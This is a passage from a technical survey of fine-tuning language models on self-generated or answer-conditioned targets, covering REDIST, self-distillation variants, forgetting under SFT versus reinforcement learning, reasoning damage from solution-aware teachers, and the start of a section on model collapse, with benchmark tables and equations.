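Solutions written with the answer in view tended to state it early. The answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of them, compared with 27% of solutions written without it. Lee and colleagues trained a copy of the model on only the early-answer solutions, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted the one line in each solution that first gave the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text, the score rose to 88.8%. Training on solutions to the same problems written without the answer gave 94.0%. The model trained on early-answer solutions seems to learn to write as if it had been given the answer, which doesn't work on a new problem.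 It also failed to finish 7.4% of its responses, compared with 0.4% for the copy trained on solutions written without the answer.

The wording of the request mattered more than whether the answer was included. Telling the model to derive the result first raised the final score from 78.9% to 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%.

The damage also depends on the model and the task. Across eight models, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points, but there was no clear loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. The difference between tasks may explain why Do and colleagues got good results from reasoning written with the answer in view. Their questions were about long documents, so the reasoning could draw on evidence also available at test time.

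### Repairing the student's own attempt

Another way to keep the wording familiar is to correct only the mistakes in the student's own attempt. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 make the smallest possible corrections to Mistral's answers. Training on the corrected answers gave an average score of 46.8% over five tasks, the same as training on GPT-4's own answers, which were about a fifth longer. The corrected answers matched GPT-4's own even though they still contained some mistakes, because GPT-4 often failed to fix the errors.

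REDIST, which Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the Answer*, turns this idea into a full method for questions about supplied documents:

1. The student writes four attempts at each question. The developer chooses one, preferring attempts with the right answer.
2. A larger model writes four edited versions. It receives the verified answer only if the student's attempt was wrong.
3. A frozen copy of the student reads the question, the documents and each version of the reasoning, and then gives an answer. The developer keeps the versions that lead it to the right answer and trains on the one that makes this answer most probable.

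If no version passes, the developer uses the original attempt if it was right, and otherwise trains on the answer alone.

A short answer after long reasoning supplies very little of an ordinary SFT loss, which averages over all tokens. REDIST therefore adds a second loss on the answer tokens:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{answer}}$$

With α at 0.15, a 5-token answer after 300 tokens of reasoning has about 16% of the total weight, instead of less than 2%.

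Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with Qwen3-14B as the editor, on 4,000 MuSiQue questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They dropped 309 questions because of formatting problems. The student had failed on 1,625 of the rest, and the editor produced a usable repair for 1,004 of these. Repairs changed about 30% of an attempt's tokens, while edits to correct attempts changed about 1%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MuSiQue and on three tests not used in training.

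| Training targets | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's correct attempts, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Larger model's reasoning, chosen by rank-surprisal ratio | 56.8 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training on answers alone did almost as well as REDIST on MuSiQue but much worse on the other tests. The strongest competing method, MBT-R, also edits the student's attempts. It scored 57.9% on MuSiQue and 63.3% on 2Wiki.

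When the larger model wrote its reasoning without seeing the student's attempt, accuracy fell to 55.4% on MuSiQue, 57.0% on HotpotQA and 48.3% on 2Wiki. The attempt is therefore a useful starting point, though the 20-point drop on 2Wiki is suspiciously large compared with the drops on the other two. The published error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs.

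Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from learning to answer within the 1,024-token limit on responses. A Qwen response that hit the limit before giving an answer scored zero.

The check by the frozen copy can also miss an unsupported claim in the reasoning, because the copy is given the documents too and can find the right answer in them.

### From context distillation to Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

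A rewritten answer still gives the model one correct token at each position. In one form of self-distillation, the model instead learns to match the predictions it makes when shown extra information, which here is the outside answer.

The idea grew out of context distillation, which Snell, Klein and Zhong described in 2022. The teacher is a model with useful text in its prompt, such as instructions or worked examples, and the student is the same model without that text. According to *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), earlier versions usually kept the same extra text for every question and trained the student on text the teacher had written.

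Shenfeld and colleagues changed both of these features. Their method is called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, a name that the 2024 restating method also uses. The student writes a response *y* to a question *x* alone, and a copy that also sees the reference answer *c* gives its probabilities at each position. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence

$$D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

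Shenfeld and colleagues also read the objective as reinforcement learning, with a reward for each token of

$$r_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If reading the reference answer raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the reward is −2.30.

The working version differs from this theory in two ways. It computes forward KL at each position, which gave better results. It also sets the copy's weights to a moving average of the student's, because a frozen copy fell behind the student and an exact copy made training unstable.

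Shenfeld and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a test of choosing and calling software tools, the model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with the reference answer in its prompt. It did not seem to be merely copying, since its reasoning was valid in all 50 responses the team read. Adding the reference answer to the prompt also changed the model's predictions only about half as much as training it with SFT did (a KL divergence from the original model of 0.68, against 1.26).

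The method beat SFT on tool use, science and medicine, and lowered scores on general benchmarks much less. It also beat training on responses the copy wrote, with either hard or soft targets. The next section discusses why a model's own samples cause less forgetting.

The method can also use reference answers that contain no reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons before it answers, scored 31.2% on medical questions. SFT on short reference answers lowered its score to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Shenfeld and colleagues' method instead raised the score to 43.7%, with an average response of 4,180 tokens.

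Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which make sense only for the copy that is given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes On-Policy Self-Distillation, a variant for problems with known solutions. A copy of the student model reads a verified solution and scores each token of the student's own attempt. On mathematics benchmarks, the method used fewer tokens than reinforcement learning and gave better results than distillation on text the student hadn't written.

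### Soft targets along the reference answer

Gold-Conditioned Distillation does without the student's attempt. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the copy the question and the reference answer and prompt it to repeat the answer. They record its probabilities at each position of the reference answer *y*\*, and train the student to match them from the question alone:

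$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*, y^*_{<t})\parallel \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

Neither model has to generate any text, so the method avoids the cost of sampling.

Suppose the reference answer contains the words "First I need the parcel's mass", but the model would usually write "weight" instead of "mass". A third option, "colour", would be wrong. The probabilities in the table are invented. As before, the push on a token is its target probability minus its current probability.

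| Next token | Model's probability | Hard target | Push from hard target | Soft target | Push from soft target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass | 0.25 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| weight | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.29 | −0.31 |
| colour | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.14 |

Both targets lower the probability of "colour" by almost the same amount. But the hard target also pushes "weight" towards zero, even though it is a good word here, while the soft target lowers it only to 0.29. The copy has the answer in its context, so its probabilities distinguish the harmless alternative from the wrong word.

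Xie and colleagues describe any such target by how much probability it gives the reference token and how it divides the rest. Label smoothing, an older technique, divides the rest evenly, so it would treat "weight" and "colour" alike. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on tool use, label smoothing improved on SFT by at most about three points, and some settings made the results worse.

They also measured probabilities in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at positions where the copy was unsure of the reference token. The untrained model gave that token an average probability of 0.10, and the copy gave it 0.55. After training, the average was 0.94 with SFT and 0.86 with Gold-Conditioned Distillation. The latter left more probability for other tokens than SFT did, but much less than the copy originally had. The copy's weights follow the student's during training, so the target also changes.

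The next table compares the methods on tool use. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on tool use and the second is the average over five general benchmarks, both in percent.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning | Gold-Conditioned Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
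| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 64.9 / 61.2 |

Gold-Conditioned Distillation had the highest tool-use score for every model, but the test has only 97 questions. Its lead over SFT was eight questions for Qwen3-4B-Base and one for Llama. Over five training runs, the average lead was 6.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 5.6 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 0.9 for Llama. The same four models were also trained on three sets of science questions, where the method beat SFT in six of 12 comparisons and lost the other six. The evidence that it beats SFT is therefore good only for tool use in the two smallest models.

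Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning kept general abilities best in three of the four models. The exception was Qwen3-8B-Base, whose instruction-following score fell from 40.8% to 17.1%, although it did best on the other four benchmarks. Llama fully kept its general abilities but became much worse at using tools, and this result was stable across five runs.

Nobody has explained Llama's drop. Zhu and colleagues trained for four passes and tested the final checkpoint, while Shenfeld and colleagues typically trained for two passes on such tasks and chose the best checkpoint on validation questions. Tuning the method for Llama's tool use might recover some of the loss.

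### Facts the model has never met

Zhu and colleagues also trained three of the models on 400 questions about news more recent than the models' original training data. The test questions covered the same facts in different words.

| Model | Before training | SFT | Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning | Gold-Conditioned Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5% | 36.8% | 10.3% | 38.0% |
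| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0% | 35.5% | 7.8% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3% | 48.3% | 5.8% | 45.8% |

SFT and Gold-Conditioned Distillation did about equally well, while Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning taught the models very little at any learning rate the team tried. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the student's early attempts, which are mostly wrong. Once the student has written the wrong date for an earthquake, the copy can only score the rest of a false account. If the student instead answers that it has no information, it may never reach a position where the date belongs.

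Yet Shenfeld and colleagues had used the same method to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts about 2025 natural disasters. The model answered 89% of the questions completely correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required the facts only indirectly, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after SFT. The copy in that experiment was given both a Wikipedia article and the reference answer. The score was 75% with only the article, and lower still with only the answer. In the news test, the copy was given only a short answer, which probably explains much of the difference.

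The direction of the KL divergence also matters for new facts. Suppose the student gives the right date a probability of 0.001, the copy gives it 0.9, and one wrong date gets the remaining probability in both cases. Forward KL pushes the right date up by 0.899. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so the push is only about 0.009. When Zhu and colleagues switched Gold-Conditioned Distillation to reverse KL, accuracy on the news test fell from 38% to 11%. The direction can't explain why Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning failed, because they also ran that method with forward KL.

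Soft targets from a copy of the model don't remove the knowledge mismatch, because the copy has read the answer and can be confident about a fact that is new to the model. On TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 58.6% before training, 36.8% after SFT on the news, and 36.5% after Gold-Conditioned Distillation. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning lowered the score only to 53.9%, but the model learned few of the facts.

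### How competent must the model already be?

All these methods except the outside edits in REDIST require a model that can use an answer it is shown. In Ren and colleagues' work, Mistral could correctly restate only a quarter of the algebra solutions, and Llama 2 13B followed the examples too poorly for the method to be tried. On Shenfeld and colleagues' science test, their method did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion.

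Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning and On-Policy Self-Distillation also require the student to be able to make unaided attempts that are good enough for it to learn from the copy's scores. A developer can check for both abilities before training by testing the model with and without the reference answer in its prompt. Scores like those on tool use, 42% without the answer and 100% with it, are close to ideal because the model makes reasonable attempts alone and can use the answer fully. If the score barely rises when the answer is in the prompt, the student can learn little from the copy. If the unaided score is near zero, as in the news test, the student's attempts are a poor starting point unless the copy's prompt contains much richer material.

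Gold-Conditioned Distillation doesn't depend on the student's attempts, so it can still train a model that starts with no knowledge of a subject. But a copy of that model can do little except repeat the reference answer, so its soft targets are almost the same as hard ones. This would explain why the method did no better than SFT overall on the news.

Knowing part of a subject may not be enough for a model to learn a behaviour very different from its old one. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that doesn't write out its reasoning into one that does. Even with an example in its prompt, such a model answers much as it usually does, and training can only move the model towards what it would write with the example.

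## Do self-generated targets preserve abilities the model already had?

Models usually forget less when they train on their own current samples than on another model's responses. The main explanation is that training on its own samples keeps a model close to where it started. However, a teacher can move a model far from its starting point even when the model trains on its own text, and several 2026 experiments found forgetting or damaged reasoning in such cases.

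### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Most prompts have many good responses, so a model can learn a new task in many ways. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the way that changes the model least, measured by KL divergence.

Rejection sampling shows the idea in its simplest form. The filter removes wrong responses and scales up all the right ones equally. If the old model is right with probability *a*, then for any new distribution *Q* that is always right,

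$$D(Q \parallel P_{\text{old}}) = \log\frac{1}{a} + D(Q \parallel P_{\text{accepted}})$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when *Q* equals the distribution of accepted samples. That distribution is therefore the closest to the old model among all distributions that produce only correct responses.

The table gives an invented example in which the old model is right 40% of the time and usually writes in full sentences.

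| Response | Old model | Own accepted samples | Teacher that prefers terse answers | Outside model that is always terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, full sentences | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right, terse | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the old model | – | 0.92 | 1.47 | 2.30 |

The last three columns are equally accurate, but the further a column departs from the old model's preferred style, the larger its divergence.

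Reinforcement learning repeats this reweighting in small steps, each with new samples. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it ends at the distribution closest to the starting model among those that the model can represent and that always give right answers. Their proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two distributions it can represent, which is not generally true of neural networks.

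### Does the distance predict forgetting?

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science and tool use, using SFT and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO with dozens of settings for each. Scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level under GRPO as the model learned the new task, but fell under SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

To look for the cause, the researchers trained a much smaller network to identify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an even one, so this task also has many solutions. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. The KL divergence from the old model's predictions to the new model's, measured only on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The divergence in the other direction, which appears in the proof, accounted for 93%, while measures of how much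 the weights changed accounted for 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which labels would minimize divergence while giving perfect accuracy on the digits. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that the choice of targets matters more than the training algorithm.

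They also tested whether learning from wrong answers was what protected the model's old abilities. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with new samples at each step, gave results similar to GRPO's. An offline method that used wrong answers as negative examples gave results similar to SFT's. The protection therefore came from the on-policy samples. They have no explanation for why a shift on the new task disturbs old abilities, and they tested only moderately sized models.

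### How fresh do the samples have to be?

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT on correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO and REINFORCE. REINFORCE is simpler than GRPO and, in this experiment, only raises the probability of the model's own correct responses. Each cell of the table gives the change in accuracy on the training task, followed by the average change on other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Countdown is a set of arithmetic puzzles.

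| Model and method | Countdown | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.5 / −36.4 | +25.2 / −27.8 | +11.1 / −38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | +7.5 / +0.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +8.6 / +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +60.4 / +0.5 | +18.4 / −3.4 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | +10.4 / −29.2 | +24.2 / −5.6 | +9.4 / −14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | +11.9 / +0.1 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +6.4 / +0.6 |
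| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | +29.2 / +0.3 | +17.0 / −0.2 | +8.4 / −0.2 |

On Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing elsewhere, so it did not avoid forgetting by learning less. Many implementations of GRPO add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but removing this penalty made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval.

Responses sampled before training did not give the same protection. When Chen and colleagues ran SFT on correct responses the model had written before training, the model forgot much more than it did with GRPO, for a similar gain. Collecting new responses at the start of each pass removed most or all of the extra forgetting, and the model still matched or beat SFT on the larger model's responses.

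This counts against the simplest version of the argument, because correct samples from the untrained model are the closest targets. The likely reason is that the model doesn't learn their distribution perfectly, since it trains on a limited number of texts and can start to fit those particular texts, as in Sheikh's experiments on repetition. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then never reached the same score on the new task. Chen and colleagues also report that forgetting did not always follow KL divergence.

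Their own explanation relies on a simulation that represents a model's knowledge as a curve with two humps, one for old abilities and one near the new task. Minimising forward KL, as SFT does, stretched the new hump and took probability from the old one. Minimising reverse KL, as reinforcement learning does, moved the new hump to the new task and left the old one largely intact. When the curve had only one hump, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. The explanation therefore depends on the model keeping old and new behaviour fairly separate.

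### Learning from error messages

When a program fails a test, the error message often shows why, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the pass or fail result. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the full message. SDPO trains a model to match the predictions it makes when shown extra information. A copy of the model scores each attempt after reading the test feedback, such as a division by zero on line 73, and a successful attempt if the model wrote one.

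In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The copy's probabilities differ from the student's mainly where the code sets the end of the range. GRPO would instead apply the same correction to every token in the function.

The team also tried an offline version, in which the untrained copy wrote answers with the feedback in view and the student trained with SFT on the successful ones. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-8B.

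| Test | Before training | Offline SFT | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (the trained task) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, difficult requests | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Average of the four other tests | 43.5 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 42.4 |

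Offline SFT learned less than SDPO and forgot about twice as much, 2.1 points compared with 1.1. Most of the difference in forgetting comes from creative writing. The methods also differ in more than who wrote the text. SDPO uses soft targets from a teacher that improves during training, while offline SFT uses hard targets from the untrained copy. The teacher's improvement probably explains little, since SDPO also scored 48.8% with a frozen teacher. A teacher that exactly copied the student at every step made training unstable, and the best score was only 36.1%.

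### A sequence of tasks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested whether SDPO's advantage lasts when a model learns one subject after another. They used either SDPO or GRPO to train on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Both methods use the model's own attempts, so they differ mainly in the training signal.

SDPO learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage it scored 56.4% on AIME, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the sequence its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

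The model's scores depended heavily on how the teacher changed over time. Wang and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with teachers whose weights moved a small percentage of the way towards the student's at each step. At 5% per step, the model's scores fell almost to zero after the third subject. When trained on mathematics alone, the model scored 34.4% on AIME with this teacher. Updating the teacher by about the same total amount, but only once every ten steps, raised the score to 55.0%. The less frequent updates worked better because the teacher stayed fixed between them, so the student and teacher could not keep amplifying each other's quirks.

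The team also varied how much of the response the teacher scored. Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, but hurt in mathematics and science. They attribute the harm to long reasoning containing many tokens that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

Wang and colleagues' theory extends the argument of *RL's Razor*. GRPO rewards any correct response, so the model can keep its preferred style. An informed teacher may favour one style or layout among many correct ones, as the terse teacher in the earlier table does. That teacher's extra divergence, 1.47 − 0.92 = 0.55, is unrelated to accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that an informed teacher's target is at least as far from the old model as the closest distribution with the same success rate.

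Averaging the weights from before and after training can restore some of the lost ability. After mathematics training with a frozen teacher, a logic score fell from 81.6% to 74.5%. A version of averaging that kept only the strongest directions of change raised it to 79.4%, but the AIME score fell from 56.4% to 50.2%.

### What the teacher learned, and how

If the student writes the text in every case, differences in forgetting must come from something other than who wrote it. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) changed the teacher but kept the student, the mathematics problems and the on-policy distillation method the same. Each cell in the table shows the change in points on five mathematics tests, followed by the change on seven general tests.

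| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference solutions (no teacher) | +9.79 / −4.50 | +16.00 / −2.83 |
| Reinforcement learning (no teacher) | +6.48 / +0.23 | +14.07 / +0.75 |
| Teacher: copy trained with SFT | +2.21 / −2.72 | +13.02 / −4.14 |
| Teacher: copy trained with reinforcement learning | +6.17 / −0.24 | +14.16 / +0.75 |
| Teacher: Qwen3-14B, pre-trained only | −0.76 / −1.29 | +0.24 / −1.05 |
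| Teacher: untrained copy shown the solution | −0.62 / −0.47 | −3.01 / −0.05 |

The students largely inherited their teachers' pattern of learning and forgetting. With a teacher trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Qwen3-8B forgot even more than it did under SFT itself, although the student wrote every response. With a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, it gained just as much in mathematics and forgot nothing.

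Students learn habits of wording, among other things, from SFT-trained teachers. Those teachers often began responses with words such as "Okay" and "Alright", which the untrained students rarely used. Ignoring the teacher's signal at the first token raised mathematics scores by an average of 3.4 points and barely changed general scores.

Xu and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that models forget more when their predictions on the new task change more. They measured change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. Reinforcement learning changed Qwen2.5-7B's predictions on mathematics nearly seven times as much as distillation from a pre-trained Qwen3-8B did. Yet the distilled model lost 2.7 points on general tests, while the model trained with reinforcement learning lost nothing. On general text, the distilled model's predictions had changed about three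 times as much as the other model's.

Across all the methods, a model's change outside the new task tracked forgetting more consistently than its change on the new task. This is partly expected, since the team measured the outside change on the same tests it used to measure forgetting. Measuring change outside the task is also less convenient, because a developer has to know in advance which abilities to monitor. Still, the result shows that a small change on the new task does not guarantee that a model will keep its other abilities.

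### Does it matter who writes the response?

*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) measured learning and retention separately in 1,200 training runs. In every run, the teacher was a copy of the model that could see a reference answer. The runs differed in three ways: whether the student or the teacher wrote the response, how quickly the teacher's weights followed the student's, and the direction of the KL divergence. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B on five tasks, two of which contradicted what the models already knew. In one of those two, arithmetic problems were in base nine, but the prompt didn't mention it.

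Retention was almost the same whoever wrote the responses, with a median gap of less than one point. But on the two contradictory tasks, responses written by the teacher improved learning by a median of 8 points. A student that starts out using base ten, for example, rarely writes responses from which it could learn base nine.

The speed at which the teacher followed the student had the largest effect on learning. Accuracy rose with this speed up to a point, then fell, and the best speed depended on the task and model. For Qwen on base-nine arithmetic with reverse KL, tuning the speed raised accuracy by 42.0 points and lowered retention by only 0.6 points. At the fastest speed, 25% per step, a typical set of Qwen runs ended at or below the untrained model's accuracy on every task. This may explain why some papers recommend a frozen teacher and others a moving one.

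Compared with reverse KL, forward KL reduced Qwen's retention by about half a point but slightly increased Ministral's.

These results seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that on-policy samples were essential, but the two teams compared different things. In Zuin and colleagues' experiment, the teacher and student are versions of the same model and the targets are soft, so even the teacher's responses are fairly familiar to the student. Chen and colleagues compared on-policy samples with hard targets, some of them from a much larger model. SFT on the reference answers also caused more forgetting in Zuin and colleagues' experiment. It usually produced the most learning but reduced retention by 3 to 21 points, and most self-distillation settings retained more for the same amount of learning.

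### How a teacher that sees the solution can damage reasoning

A model can also lose part of the ability it is being trained on. When a model reasons through a hard problem, it often writes "wait" or "let me check" and then finds a mistake. A copy of the model that can see the solution gives these phrases low probability because it rarely needs them. If the model learns to match that copy, it may stop checking its work, even though it won't have the solutions to new problems.

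In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) report drops of up to 40% in mathematics performance across four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They attribute the drops to the models no longer expressing uncertainty as often. The more information the teacher had, the less often it expressed uncertainty. Training on a narrow range of problems then quickly improved results on similar problems but made the models worse on unfamiliar ones, where expressing uncertainty is more useful.

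Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models that write long reasoning before they answer. The teacher was a copy of the model that saw a full solution. After training, the average score on three mathematics contests fell for every model:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
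| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

Including the solution in the teacher's prompt caused the damage. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-8B without the solution, its score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%, but when the same teacher's prompt included the solution, the score fell to 35.0%. Training responses were limited to 4,096 tokens in both cases, so short training responses alone can't explain the drop.

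The trained models did as well as before, or better, when they had to answer within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. When allowed more than 30,000, they did worse than the original models, which benefited from longer reasoning. A benchmark with a low token limit could therefore miss the damage or even show an improvement. This may be one reason other teams report gains from the same kind of training. Another may be the type of task. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, OLMo's chemistry answers were more accurate and far shorter than with GRPO.

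Kaur and colleagues compared the larger teacher with and without the solution, token by token. In one response that ended in a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". The teacher with the solution assigned "wait" a probability about 140 times lower than the student did, at a point where stopping to check could have helped. After training with this teacher, Qwen3-1.7B used "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. Training with the teacher without the solution left the rate almost unchanged.

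It isn't clear how much of the damage comes from the missing words. Across the five models trained with their own informed copies, words for checking became 17% less frequent, but words for hedging became only about 4% less frequent and words for backtracking about 2%. The informed copies may also discourage useful choices that aren't tied to any particular word. In the thinking model the team examined, showing the copy a full solution more than halved the share of positions where several continuations were plausible.

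Giving the teacher only the final answer reduced the harm, as did turning off long reasoning during training. In a larger training run, turning it off left Qwen3-4B at 59.0% instead of 53.2%, but the model had scored 59.1% before training, so this only avoided a loss. Kaur and colleagues say they have no full solution, but note that newer versions of On-Policy Self-Distillation leave words of deliberation out of the training signal to keep training stable.

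### When can a model learn without forgetting?

*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives conditions under which self-distillation with an informed teacher should let a model learn while retaining abilities it already had. It treats reasoning as a path through a network of states. Steps within a group of similar states, such as rearranging an equation, are easy, while steps between groups, such as choosing the right theorem, are hard. The teacher's hint lists only the hard steps of a correct path, whereas SFT trains on every step.

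The proof needs two main conditions. First, related tasks must agree on the right hard step wherever they meet, so they can conflict only over easy ones. Second, the pre-trained model must already reach the right decision points reliably and give each correct hard step at least a small probability. The chance of solving an old task, even after the model has learned later ones, is then at least

$$1 - O(KM\epsilon_1) - O(KM\xi)$$

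*K* is the number of groups, *M* is the largest number of useful decision points in a group, and ε₁ is the chance of reaching a wrong decision point. The last term shrinks as the model trains on the old task. The middle term stays because self-distillation doesn't change the easy steps, so the pre-trained model's mistakes in them remain. The proof also requires an amount of training that grows exponentially with *K*, since the student has to reach each decision point on its own.

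SFT can correct those mistakes, but it overwrites easy steps that old tasks still need. Suppose an old task has ten equally likely correct paths and a new task conflicts with six of them. Enough SFT on the new task drives the probability of those six towards zero, so success on the old task falls to at most about 40%.

These conditions are strict, and base-nine arithmetic breaks the first because the same problem now has a different right answer. The proof also assumes separate weights for each state, but a real network shares its weights, so correcting its behavior in one state can affect others. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, which learned algebra and then probability, self-distillation preserved algebra and SFT did not. But Uemura and Suzuki let each hint change the teacher only at a mistaken step, and capped the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the hint at 0.1, so the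 teacher could never change the student much.

Good scores on complete problems can also hide gaps. If the pre-trained model almost never reaches some part of the network, the student gets no training there. Uemura and Suzuki prove that the student can then solve nearly every problem from the beginning and still fail to continue from a half-finished solution in that part.

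## What happens when a model is trained on generated text again and again?

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, small errors can build up until the text loses its variety or stops making sense. This is called model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divide it into two stages. First the model loses rare content, and later its output narrows until it barely resembles the original text.

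Researchers use the term "model collapse" to mean different things. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) lists four uses: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and quirks that get stronger with each generation. Some of the disagreement about collapse comes from teams measuring different things.

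### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. A finite sample leaves out some of what the model could have produced. The next model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Training may also miss the best fit, even if the model could represent it.

Finite sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times. The chance that a given face never comes up is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%, and at least one of the six faces is missing about 73% of the time. A model fitted to rolls that lack a face gives that face a probability of zero, so neither it nor any later model trained on its output will produce that face. More faces disappear over later rounds until only one is left. Chance errors that mostly cancel out in a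 single round can therefore do lasting harm over many rounds.

A distribution can also narrow gradually. Suppose each model is a normal distribution fitted to *n* samples from the one before, with the variance measured around the sample mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance after *k* rounds is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

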